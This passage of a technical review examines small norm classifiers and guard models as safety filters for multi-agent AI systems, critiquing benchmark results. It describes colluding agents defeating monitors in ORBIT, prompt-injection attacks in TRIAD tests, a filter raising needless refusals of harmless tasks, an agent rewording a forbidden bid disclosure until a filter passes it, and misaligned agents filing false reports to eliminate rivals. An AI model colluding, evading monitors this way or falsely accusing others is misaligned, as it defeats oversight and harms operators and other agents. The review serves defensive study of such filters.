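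The three test sets were ATBench and two collections in which each item comes with a written policy. The scores are F1:

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion), the starting point | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard (0.6 billion) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG (4 billion) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4 billion) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
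| GPT-5.2, prompted | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

The improvement over Qwen3Guard looks large, and versions of UniGuard with 4 and 8 billion parameters did less than 1.1 points better on any test, which seems to confirm that training matters more than size. But UniGuard's F1 of 66.4 on ATBench may be no better than that of a program that flags everything. If half of the trajectories are unsafe, as in the original ATBench, such a program has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. Pham and colleagues don't report accuracy or recall, which would show whether UniGuard can tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones.

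There is some evidence that UniGuard does more than flag everything. When it left out its least confident judgements, about 27% of the total, its F1 on the rest of ATBench rose to 75. The average gap between confidence and accuracy also fell, from 49 percentage points for the original Qwen3Guard to 8 for UniGuard, largely because of a third training loss that penalises confidence not supported by the other versions of the same case.

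PolicyGuardBench is closer to the sealed-bid problem because the model has to apply a stated policy to an agent's record. PolicyGuard, which was trained for this task, did best there but found almost none of the unsafe trajectories on ATBench, where no policy was given. When Pham and colleagues added policy examples to UniGuard's training, its PolicyGuardBench score rose from 64.8 to 70.3, while its other two scores barely changed. The gain is less surprising because the added examples came from the same benchmark's training set.

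None of the three test sets consists of dialogues between agents. Removing the multi-agent records from UniGuard's training lowered its scores by 1.2 to 3.3 points, so those records help somewhat with other material. Some of that loss may come from training on a quarter less data. The researchers make no claim about new kinds of failure that emerge when agents interact.

### One action alone or with its history

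A live monitor has to decide about an action before the record is complete. It can judge the action alone or together with what came before. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared these two designs in systems of several agents. One monitor kept no memory of earlier actions, and the other, called a guardian, used the history. Both were general language models working from instructions, not fine-tuned classifiers. The table gives the share of runs in which the harmful goal succeeded:

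| Source of the harm | No monitor | Action alone | Action with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request to browser agents | 36% | 10% | 9% |
| Harmful request to coding agents | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| One compromised coding agent | 72% | 12% | 12% |
| Two colluding coding agents | 30% | 30% | 34% |

The history made almost no difference. In the first three rows, single actions apparently revealed enough that the history could add little. It should have helped with collusion, but there neither monitor prevented anything. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless in isolation. This explains why the monitor without memory failed, but less obviously why the guardian did too.

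One possible reason is that the guardian still had to approve or reject one action at a time, and might not have assessed the actions' combined effect. The collusion result also rests on 50 runs per design, with 95% intervals of 19% to 44% for the first monitor and 22% to 48% for the guardian, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from history. It also doesn't show how a small classifier would perform after training on harm spread over several agents.

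In the example of the two bids, which history the classifier reads would matter as much as how long that history is. The buyer agent's history contains one half of the disclosure, and the record-keeping agent's history contains the other. A classifier could instead receive everything that any agent has told the supplier agent and determine whether the supplier agent can now work out a rival's bid. This input would contain both halves and, for a disclosure rule, leave out most of the irrelevant messages.

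### The cost of reading the whole record

Rereading the full history for each new message greatly increases the number of tokens a classifier must process. For 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, it would read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens, about 50 times the 100,000 it would read if it judged each message alone. This length is realistic, since *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports that a typical session with the coding agent Claude Code exceeds 100,000 tokens.

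A decoder can avoid much of the repetition by storing its calculations for text it has already read, because later tokens don't change them. An encoder can't do this because each token's representation also depends on the tokens after it. AgentTrust saves work by comparing digital fingerprints of blocks of text to find the new parts and sending those to a large judge model.

Yang also uses ordinary code to track seven hand-written patterns of dangerous steps, such as reading a secret and later sending data out. This takes very little computation, but it catches only sequences that somebody anticipated. Catching the two messages about the bids would require a different kind of rule, because they disclose the price in either order.

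Small models also get little training on long records. UniGuard accepts up to 16,000 tokens, but its multi-agent training records average only about 1,000. A session of 100,000 tokens would have to be cut into pieces or summarised first, and either step could separate the two messages that together reveal the bid.

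## Norms that differ between cultures, communities and groups

A classifier learns the judgements of the people who labelled its training data. A model trained on Moral Stories, whose contributors nearly all lived in the United States, will therefore apply American expectations to a family in China or a group of software agents. An operator can change this by retraining the model on other people's judgements or by stating the norm in the input. If nobody has written the norm down, a person or a model has to infer it from how the group behaves.

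### Majority opinion and agreed policy

Suppose 70% of annotators come from a community where refusing a gift is rude, and 30% from one where it is polite. If they all label by their own custom, the majority label for a refusal is always "violation". A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will score 100% on test data from the same annotators and be wrong about every refusal in the second community. More labels from the same people wouldn't reveal the problem.

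Majority labels also hide the disagreement itself, because a vote of 7 to 3 produces the same label as a unanimous one. An engineer can preserve the difference by training on the share of votes for "violation", *q*, instead of the winning label:

loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

This loss is lowest when the model's score *p* equals *q*, so training on the divided vote moves the score towards 0.7 instead of 1. The operator still has to decide whether to block a message that 70% of people would object to.

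One objection to moral classifiers is that their labels record what some people think, which may differ from what is right. A majority can be mistaken, and a model that reproduces its opinion adds no evidence for it. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, treat what language models learn about norms as descriptive, not prescriptive. The usual reply to the objection is that a filter only has to enforce a policy that the people responsible for the system have agreed on, not settle moral questions.

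The reply works well for the sealed-bid rule. A company may forbid its agents to disclose bids, and the classifier then has to recognise disclosures, whatever anyone thinks about the ethics of auctions. It works less well for a policy such as "treat suppliers respectfully", because the classifier will rely on its annotators' opinions of what "respectfully" means. The supplier whose messages the filter blocks may also never have agreed to the policy. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2026), in *FanarGuard*, point out that alignment involves deciding which values to encode as well as making models follow them, and accuracy figures can't settle which values to encode. The reply therefore justifies filters for specific rules, provided that annotators apply the policy rather than their own opinions, but it doesn't justify presenting a classifier's output as a moral verdict.

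### Training on reversed norms

Kiehne and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can make a model adopt norms that the majority rejects. They had no large datasets from minority communities, so they reversed the norms in Moral Stories. In deontic logic, an act that is not forbidden is either obligatory or optional, so each norm has two kinds of opposite. For a norm against eating meat, the labels would be:

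| Norm | Eats a salad | Eats a steak |
|---|---|---|
| You should not eat meat (original) | No violation | Violation |
| It is okay to eat meat (optional) | No violation | No violation |
| You should eat meat (reversed) | Violation | No violation |

A language model wrote the new norms, and raters accepted about 95% of a sample of 200. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with 66 million to 2.7 billion parameters to judge an action together with a norm. These are the accuracies of three of them, where guessing would give 50% on the original and reversed norms:

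| Model | Trained on original norms: original | reversed | Trained on all three sets: original | reversed | optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million) | 78.0% | 22.1% | 70.0% | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| RoBERTa (355 million) | 92.5% | 43.7% | 89.1% | 86.4% | 99.5% |
| ALBERT (223 million) | 94.2% | 45.5% | 90.8% | 88.1% | 99.6% |

After training on the original norms, all the models did worse than guessing on the reversed ones. DistilBERT's scores on the original and reversed norms add up to 100%, as they would if it gave each action the same label under both. It had apparently learned which actions people disapprove of and made almost no use of the norm's direction. ALBERT's scores add up to about 140%, so it must have classified at least 40% of the actions correctly under both norms.

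RoBERTa scored 91.4% on the reversed norms when trained on them alone, nearly as high as on the originals. The models had presumably absorbed the majority's norms in earlier training, but this didn't prevent them from adapting. However, reversing every norm makes adaptation easy, since a model that has learned the majority's norms only has to swap two labels. Vegetarians reject one of the majority's norms but share most of the others, so a model trained for them would have to learn which norms to reverse. Kiehne and colleagues name the artificial norms as their strongest limitation.

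Training on all three sets, which works like the contrast pairs for sealed bids, greatly improved accuracy on reversed norms. Accuracy on the original norms fell by 3 points for ALBERT and 8 for DistilBERT, so DistilBERT, the smallest model, handled conflicting norms less well. Models that started from random parameters learned to answer "moral" every time.

### GPT-4o and the speakers' stated identity

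A verdict can also depend on who is speaking, even when the words stay the same. In *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether short exchanges between people from different countries contained a cross-cultural violation. They wrote eight exchanges, four with a violation. In one, a speaker who is used to hierarchy asks for help matching a presentation to the other speaker's vision, and the other speaker dismisses the request as unnecessary. They varied the stated age, gender and nationality of both speakers, which produced 512 versions.

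GPT-4o detected 92 of the 256 violations (36%) and raised one false alarm. (The published specificity of 98.92% is actually the precision. The counts give a specificity of 99.6%.) Detection varied with details that the researchers considered irrelevant:

| Speakers | Violations detected |
|---|---|
| Both aged 40–59 | 47% |
| Sender aged 18–25, receiver aged 40–59 | 25% |
| Two men | 47% |
| Two women | 34% |
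| A man and a woman | 31% |

Age may be somewhat relevant, since many cultures expect younger people to defer to older ones. The differences by gender are harder to defend, because nothing in these workplace messages depends on gender.

GPT-4o detected none of the violations between Indian and Mexican speakers, but 75% of those where a Mexican wrote to a German. Weng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training data from Europe and North America, but the design of the test offers a simpler explanation. The researchers assigned nationalities using a theory that rates countries on acceptance of hierarchy and tolerance of uncertainty. India and Mexico differ only on the second, so this pair appeared only in the exchanges about uncertainty, where GPT-4o missed 95% of violations whoever was speaking. At that rate, it would be expected to detect violations in only one or two of the pair's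 32 versions, so detecting none is not surprising.

The study covers only four distinct violations and didn't test a small classifier, but an operator can still use its method. Messages between agents rarely mention age, but they often contain company names, countries and job titles. An operator could swap these details where the norm doesn't depend on them and count how many verdicts change, to see whether a filter treats some senders differently.

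### A filter for Arabic and English

FanarGuard is a set of small filters for chatbots whose users mainly speak Arabic. If a user asks whether eating frog meat is acceptable, a chatbot may answer that it is safe and a delicacy. That answer is harmless by general safety standards but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies. FanarGuard therefore gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural fit, and an operator can set a threshold for each.

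To create examples about culture, Fatehkia and colleagues had language models write roughly 22,000 questions on subjects such as family, gender roles and religion. Other models answered them, following instructions to apply either Arab and Middle Eastern norms or Western ones. A panel of language models then scored the answers. The researchers used the panel's average score for harmlessness but its lowest score for cultural fit. If three judges give 5, 5 and 2, the average is 4 and the lowest score is 2, so the strictest judge determines the cultural label. This is a policy choice, and a majority vote would have produced a more permissive filter.

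Three bilingual annotators rated 1,448 pairs of questions and answers for comparison. Many of the questions came from a chat service whose users had flagged the original answers as culturally wrong. The table gives the mean error in points on the five-point scale and the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect:

| Rater | Mean error | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
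| One annotator, compared with the other two | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Prompted large models | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| FanarGuard (0.4 billion parameters) | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| FanarGuard (2 billion) | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| FanarGuard (4 billion) | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the filter agrees with the annotators better than they agree with one another. The mean error supports this only narrowly, and the comparison favours the filter because the researchers compared it with the average of all three annotators, but compared each annotator with the average of only two, which is a noisier standard. Measured by correlation, the annotators agree with one another better than any of the filters agrees with them. A filter that avoids extreme scores can have a low mean error even if it is poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

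The two larger versions still did better than the prompted models. The smallest did not, although it nearly matched the larger two on general safety tests (an F1 of 0.83 in English, compared with 0.84 for the 2-billion-parameter version). Cultural fit seems harder for a very small model to learn than harmlessness.

A filter trained mainly on English can fail in another language even when the norms are the same. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter filter, averaged an F1 of 0.86 on English safety tests and 0.57 on Arabic translations of them. The 2-billion-parameter FanarGuard scored 0.84 in English and 0.82 in Arabic.

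The annotators disagreed most about debatable topics, answers with invented content, and factual questions that made them uncomfortable. Fatehkia and colleagues chose subjects on which Arab and Western views contrast sharply, and did not model differences among Arab societies. Someone who holds a minority view in one of those societies can object to FanarGuard for the same reason an Arab user can object to a filter trained on American opinions.

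### Supplying the norm when the model runs

FanarGuard needed more than 400,000 examples for its cultural score, and in the SLM-Mod study even single Reddit communities each had their own fine-tuned models. Supplying the norm in the input avoids this, but someone or something has to find the right norm. Norm-RAG, the system that Sahu and colleagues tested on recorded conversations, retrieves it from documents in four steps:

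1. It divides the documents into passages, starting a new one where a sentence differs too much in meaning from the one before, and then merges similar neighbours.
2. A language model describes each passage by the speaker's intention, the relationship between the speakers, the typical wording and the situation.
3. The model describes the current turn in the same way. The system compares the two sets of descriptions and averages the four similarities, so values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 give a passage a score of 0.75.
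4. A model re-ranks the best passages. The classifier reads them with the recent dialogue and notes on the previous turn, then names the norm and says whether the speaker followed it.

All the models in the next table received the conversation so far, with or without Norm-RAG:

| Model | Right norm, without | with | Followed or violated, without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 57.4% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 54.4% |
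| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 67.8% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 62.3% | 67.9% | 57.1% | 60.2% |

The smallest model gained the most. Phi-4 became slightly worse at recognising violations, and Sahu and colleagues suspect that the longer input interfered with its reasoning. The drop is only about 12 of the 835 utterances, so it could be chance. The scores for violations look very low, given that a program that always answered "followed" would match the 88% of labels that mark adherence. An answer probably counts as correct only if the model also identifies the right norm, which would explain why the violation score is always lower than the norm score.

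Having the documents helped less than finding the right passage in them. With fixed-length passages, Qwen3 named the right norm in 63.2% of cases, barely more than without the documents. Dividing the text by meaning raised this to 65.1%, and using the four descriptions raised it to 67.0%. Running the three open models took about 30 GPU hours, or roughly 43 seconds per utterance for each model, which is far too slow to filter every message.

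*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) also separates finding a norm from applying it. One large model selects the norms relevant to a user's question, and a second checks a chatbot's answer against them. The system can first narrow the list of norms by country, or by whether they govern how people treat one another or how an AI system treats a person. A chatbot can't itself break a rule about tipping waiters, but it can advise a user to break it. Agent dialogues would need a further category for norms between agents. Cheng and colleagues present their results as a demonstration because human experts haven't yet validated the two models' judgments.

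A small model that receives the right norm still has to determine what the norm requires and whether it covers the action. Kiehne and colleagues tested these abilities separately. Even a small BERT could classify norms as making something obligatory, forbidden or optional with about 98% accuracy. A second model decided whether an action matched the behaviour described in the norm, for example whether eating a steak counts as eating meat. It didn't see whether the norm approved of the behaviour, so the majority's opinion had less opportunity to affect its answer. Together, the two models judged 90.1% of actions correctly under the original norms and 87.9% under the reversed ones, about as well as ALBERT after training on all three sets.

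Matching is therefore the harder part, especially when an agent discloses something only indirectly. The test didn't measure whether a model can detect that none of the supplied norms applies, because every action in Moral Stories comes with a relevant norm.

### Norms that only the group knows

Some norms are never written down. For example, a group of purchasing agents might ignore every message without an order number, though no rule requires this. One of the agents might also sign its messages "Best regards", which nobody requires. A new supplier agent that left out the order number would get no reply, and the reason would not appear in the log.

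Three studies from 2026 make a language model the newcomer to a group and measure how well it adapts its own behaviour, not how well it labels other agents' messages. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) used simulated group chats with hidden norms, such as responding to bad exam results with dark jokes instead of sympathy. Other language models played the group members and reacted when the newcomer broke the norm. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed course after 84% of these reactions, and Mistral Medium 3.1 after 58%. Across the six models tested, direct criticism worked better than mockery (80% versus 61%).

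The models were worse at learning by observation. A newcomer that learns from others should commit fewer further breaches if it has seen more examples of the norm before its first breach. Only Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed this pattern, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. The correlations were close to zero for the other four models, all of which had at least 27 billion parameters. Habits from training also interfered. On average, the models complied 99% of the time when the group used informal address, but 64% when it used formal address.

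In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Gemma joined two other agents to debate exam questions. The group enforced an arbitrary norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and answered violations only with "No response." A record of the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. A separate component that edited the newcomer's messages helped, but the benefit varied widely between norms.

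The researchers then gave individual group members harmless habits that nobody enforced. The components that followed the real norm best tended to copy more of these habits. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the inferred rule also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Making the habits burdensome didn't help. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, previously the best model for the component, lost over half of both its accuracy and its compliance under a 200-word limit with habits such as opening with a sonnet.

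*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem in a simulated world of cafés and shops with 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. The model being tested entered as a newcomer and had 200 steps to learn the norm from the others' behaviour and from a red cross that marked each violation. It then had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 91% when the researchers told it the norm. Four small open models succeeded in 0% to 3%, partly because they often failed to complete the tasks at all.

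The models learned most from their own violations, less from those of others and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that a nonexistent rule was in force, although other agents had done what it would forbid 173 times without punishment. This weakness matters for a classifier that monitors a group, because the classifier commits no violations and can learn only from the other agents.

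Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to judge from past interactions whether another agent's proposed action breaks the hidden norm, a task much like a norm classifier's. The model improved at this task but still never succeeded as a newcomer facing unfamiliar norms. Training on judging and acting together raised success to 13.7%, which seems to be 7 of 51 attempts. A classifier doesn't have to act, so the model's failure after training on judging alone is weak evidence of how well it could judge violations of a norm it hadn't trained on.

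The copied habits probably do carry over to classifiers. A model that learns the purchasing group's norms from its messages may flag every message without "Best regards", and these false alarms would fall mainly on newcomers. Comparing messages that differ in one feature can prevent this:

| Order number | "Best regards" | Does the group reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
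| Yes | No | Yes |

The last row shows that the group doesn't require the sign-off. The second row suggests that it requires the order number, though that one message could have gone unanswered for another reason.

GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it knew the norm, which suggests that a person or a large model can infer the rule from many such comparisons and write it down, and a small classifier can then apply it to each message. The operator should read the rule before the classifier uses it, because groups also punish good conduct. If supplier agents are fixing prices and shut out the one that reports them, a classifier that learns from their reactions will flag the report as a violation.

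## Use as a safety filter

A norm classifier becomes a safety filter when an operator uses its output to trigger an action, such as holding back a flagged message. The filter's usefulness depends on its accuracy and on the operator's choices about when to run the classifier, what a flag triggers, and how many false alarms to accept, since false alarms usually outnumber real violations when most agents behave properly.

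### Where the filter sits and what a flag triggers

The classifier can read a message before its recipient does, read a planned action before the agent carries it out, or search the logs afterwards. In the packaging example, these positions would work as follows:

| Position | What the classifier reads | Possible violation | What a flag can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | A draft message and its recipient | The buyer agent tells the supplier agent what the rival bid | The disclosure |
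| Before an action | A tool call and its arguments | The buyer agent shares the spreadsheet of bids | The disclosure |
| Afterwards | The complete record | The record-keeping agent never reported the new price | A repetition, or the harm if the user can still cancel |

Checks made before a message is delivered or an action is taken must be fast, because the agents have to wait for them. A search of the logs can take hours and use a larger model. It is also suited to finding neglected duties and harm spread over several messages, which a classifier can seldom recognise in a single draft.

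*A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for chatbots, in which small models check the user's input before it reaches the large model and the large model's answer before it reaches the user. Llama Guard checks both inputs and answers. Prompt Guard, which is built on a DeBERTa encoder, checks only inputs but is faster and cheaper to run. In agent dialogues, every message is one agent's output and another's input, so a single check can cover both if the classifier's input identifies the sender and the recipient.

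When the classifier flags a message, the system can block it, return it to the sender with feedback, pass it to a larger model or a person, or count it against the sender. The harm from a mistake depends on the response. A needless review wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, and a wrongly blocked message may delay an order, but an agent removed by mistake can do no further work. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for review and should set a much higher one for removal.

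### Rare violations and a second reviewer

Suppose agents exchange 10,000 messages and 100 of them (1%) violate a norm. A small classifier with a recall of 85% finds 85 of these. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Only about 15% of its 580 flags are correct, so a filter that blocks every flagged message would stop nearly six harmless messages for each violation it catches.

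A larger model can review the flags before anything happens. If it has a recall of 95% and the same false-positive rate of 5%, it confirms about 81 of the real violations and 25 of the false flags:

| Set-up | Violations flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| Large model alone | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Small model, then large model on its flags | 81 | 25 | 77% |

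Using the large model alone would hardly raise the share of correct flags. The improvement comes from requiring both models to flag a message. Before any check, the odds that a message is a violation are 1 to 99. Each flag multiplies these odds by the model's recall divided by its false-positive rate, which is 17 for the small model and 19 for the large one. After two flags, the odds are 17 × 19 / 99, or about 3.3 to 1. A single classifier with a recall of 85% would need a false-positive rate of about 0.26% to reach the same odds. The review also takes fairly little compute, because the large model processes 580 messages instead of 10,000.

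This calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, so the large model is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless message that the small model wrongly flagged than any other harmless message. In practice, some messages are hard for both models to classify. If the large model confirms 30% of the small model's false flags instead of 5%, about 149 remain, and only 35% of the final flags are correct. If both models wrongly flag exactly the same messages, the review removes no false flags.

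The two models are especially likely to share errors when the small one learned from the large one. *HarmAug* describes distilling a large guard model into a smaller one to save memory and time. The small model tends to perform worse than the large one because the labelled examples of harmful requests lack variety, so the researchers used another language model to generate more. If the large model then reviews the small model's flags, it will tend to confirm the errors it passed on. A reviewer from a different model family, trained on different data, should catch more of them.

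Shared misses can instead lead the operator to overestimate the small model's recall. The large model reviews only the messages that the small one flagged, so it can't catch the 15 violations that the small model missed. Suppose the large model's own five misses are all among those 15. It then confirms all 85 flagged violations, which makes the pair look slightly better than in the table. But if the operator has the large model check the unflagged messages for missed violations, it finds only 10 of the 15. Unaware of the other five, the operator would calculate the small model's recall as 85/95, or 89%, when it is actually 85%.

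To recover some of the missed violations, the system has to send the large model some unflagged messages too. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) proposes choosing between a small and a large guard model for each input, because small guard models handle most inputs reliably but often fail on a small number of hard ones that a larger model gets right. In the example above, suppose the operator also sends the 500 highest-scoring unflagged messages, and these contain 8 of the 15 missed violations. The large model would find 7 or 8 of them and add about 25 false flags. Recall would rise from 81% to 88%, while the share of flags that are correct would fall from 77% to 64%.

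### A search engine's filter and Uber's

*SLM as Guardian* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2024), from the South Korean search company Naver, made an early case for a separate small filter. The aim was to protect a search engine built on a large language model from harmful questions, such as how to hack into a social media account. Training the large model itself to refuse such questions is expensive and can make it less helpful, so Kwon and colleagues instead trained one small model to recognise them and write safe replies. They report that it matched or beat publicly available language models at both tasks. The comparison was with models from 2024, and the filter judged single questions from people, so the study is mainly of interest as a forerunner of filters for agents.

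*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. One check reads the user's request before the agent does, and another reads the agent's reply before the user does. Both compare the text with written lists of what that agent should and shouldn't do. A ride-booking assistant, for example, should not give medical advice, even if the advice is harmless. Because customers wait for both checks, the researchers wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which run on outside servers, couldn't do this consistently.

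That left models that Uber could run itself. The table shows the share of requests each of them let through and its median response time:

| Model | Legitimate requests | Requests outside the agent's job | Attacks | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
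| Qwen3 mixture (30 billion) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL (30 billion) | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |

Uber chose the Qwen3 mixture, even though that model let through more attacks than any other in the table. The choice makes sense when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 stops 93 of them but also blocks at least 690 legitimate requests, so at most 12% of its blocks are correct. The mixture stops 85 attacks and blocks at most 99 legitimate requests, so at least 46% of its blocks are correct.

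A mixture model is divided into many parts, and only a few of them process each token. This one uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token, so it needs as much computation as a small language model and ran faster than the 8-billion-parameter model. It still stores all its parameters, which takes as much memory as a medium-sized model.

The poor results of the smaller models don't show what fine-tuning could achieve, because they were general models working from written lists. Pal and colleagues also tried a fine-tuned classifier, which did well on the agents in its training data but worse on new agents or when an agent's permitted tasks changed. They rejected it because it would need regular retraining. They report its accuracy only as "medium", so we can't tell how far behind it was. Uber has many agents whose tasks keep changing, but a company with one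 purchasing system and stable rules would have less reason to reject fine-tuning.

Much of the filter's speed comes from how Uber runs the model. About 93% of the input consists of instructions and lists that stay the same between requests, so the system stores and reuses the calculations for that part. The model then writes a single token, allow or block. On one processor handling 5 to 50 requests per second, the median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks took no more than about 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took over 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 requests per second. These times exclude delays in the network and the rest of the application.

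The speed tests also limit each input to 4,096 tokens, and in production the system rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed its length limit. If most of these prompts are legitimate, rejecting them would alone push the false-block rate above the under 1% that Pal and colleagues report, so their figure probably excludes them. The length limit would be a bigger problem for agent dialogues, where the model may need many earlier messages to classify the current one.

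A benchmark for comparing ways of writing the rules contains 2,180 messages to and from four kinds of assistant, including banking and travel assistants. With only a general description of the assistant, the filter was right in 85.7% of cases. A list of permitted tasks raised this to 93.2%, and revising the list after studying the errors raised it to 95.9%. With only a list of forbidden behaviour, the filter was right in 71.2% of cases. It caught 87% of the attacks but only 15% of the harmless requests outside the assistant's job. The comparison is biased towards the list of permitted tasks because the benchmark's labels were based on that list.

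Most rules for agents are closer to the list of forbidden behaviour. "Do not disclose a rival's bid", for example, doesn't tell the classifier what a buyer agent is supposed to do. An operator could add a short list of the agent's normal tasks, such as requesting quotes and placing orders, and treat everything else as suspicious. But using both lists raised the share of legitimate messages that Uber's filter blocked, from 3.6% to 8.2%, and slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

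Uber changes the filter mostly by editing the lists. A revised list first runs in shadow mode, in which the filter judges live traffic but blocks nothing, and a person has to approve the list before it takes effect. To estimate error rates, Uber has a stronger model judge samples of real traffic without access to the filter's decisions. Reviewers then examine the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Only the cases of agreement can reveal errors that both models make.

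The published tests cover single messages between a user and an agent. They don't show that the filter can stop forbidden tool calls made during a dialogue or harm that develops over several turns. Pal and colleagues list both as future work, and a filter for agents that talk to one another would have to handle them.

### Feedback that lets an agent revise its action

Many flagged messages are partly legitimate. When the benchmark messages combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, Uber's filter blocked 92% of them, and with them the permitted request. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tried to save the permitted part. Their system, TRIAD, checks each action that an agent plans before the agent carries it out. The classifier, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters called Tri-Guard, has three possible verdicts:

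- Proceed: the agent carries out the action.
- Update: the agent receives written feedback and plans a different action, which Tri-Guard then checks again. The agent gets up to three attempts.
- Refuse: the agent explains that it can't help and stops.

In the packaging dialogue, Tri-Guard would read the buyer agent's draft, "They bid 4,200 euros", and return feedback that the user asked for the best price and that this answer would help the supplier instead. The buyer agent could then decline to discuss other bids and continue negotiating. Blocking the draft instead would leave the supplier agent waiting for an answer.

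To train Tri-Guard, the researchers collected 5,288 tasks and had other agents attempt them. GPT-5.4 wrote an analysis and a verdict for each run, and the researchers discarded runs whose verdict contradicted the known answer. The label was "update" if the agent had followed an attacker's hidden instruction during a legitimate task, and "refuse" if it had carried out a harmful request from the user.

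They tested the system on 51 ordinary tasks combined with 40 attacks. In each case an instruction to do something harmful appeared either in the user's request or in the result of a tool call. Averaged over four agents, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were:

| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) without the extra training | 5% | 26% |
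| Tri-Guard | 10% | 69% |

The same model stopped more attacks without the extra training, but mostly by making the agent abandon the task. Training it to request revisions more than doubled the number of completed tasks, but also let about twice as many attacks succeed. An operator might prefer the model without the extra training when a single successful attack would do serious harm, such as when disclosing one bid would ruin a purchase.

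Feedback alone doesn't make an agent change its plan. Sun and colleagues also found that existing guard models detected only 59% of the attacks on average. Even when a guard model detected an attack, the attack usually still succeeded, and the agent seldom completed the original task. TRIAD gives the agent feedback on what to change, and the agent can't use a tool until Tri-Guard accepts the new plan. When Tri-Guard required an update, one revision was enough in 93% of cases, and only 2.5% reached the limit.

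Tri-Guard also made the agents refuse more harmless tasks. On a separate set of such tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, it raised the average refusal rate from 1.6% to 15.6%. For GPT-5.1, which was already fairly careful, the combined score for helpfulness and safety fell slightly, from 80.3 to 79.7. On the 51 ordinary tasks without attacks, however, agents did nearly as well with Tri-Guard as without a filter, so the rate of needless refusals depends heavily on the kind of task.

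Generating feedback is slow. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the average step took 7.0 seconds instead of 1.9, and in the worst case the filter added 24 seconds. This delay is probably acceptable for purchasing agents, but Uber's customers would notice it. An operator could save time by requesting feedback only for actions that a faster classifier has flagged.

The agents in these tests had been misled, and most returned to their task once the filter pointed out the problem. An agent trying to break the rule could use the same feedback to find a wording that passes. If the filter rejects "They bid 4,200 euros", the buyer agent might try "you have about 200 euros of room", and it gets three attempts. An operator can limit this by counting every request for revision against the agent, even if the final message is harmless.

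### Removing agents and the cost of wrongful flags

A filter with a 5% false-positive rate will flag an innocent agent about five times in every 100 messages, so a rule that removes agents after one flag would soon remove almost all of them. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, in which competing agents could report one another for breaking norms, show how other ways of handling accusations work.

Half of the agents in each simulation were misaligned. In the main experiments, the researchers made them by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, none of it about marketing, chatbots or fishing. Nobody trained these agents to file false reports, but in the marketing and chatbot settings they filed them much more often than the other agents, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. In the fishing setting, most of their reports were true. An agent that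 overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offender. In a purchase, the supplier agent would gain from getting its rival removed, whether or not the rival had broken a rule.

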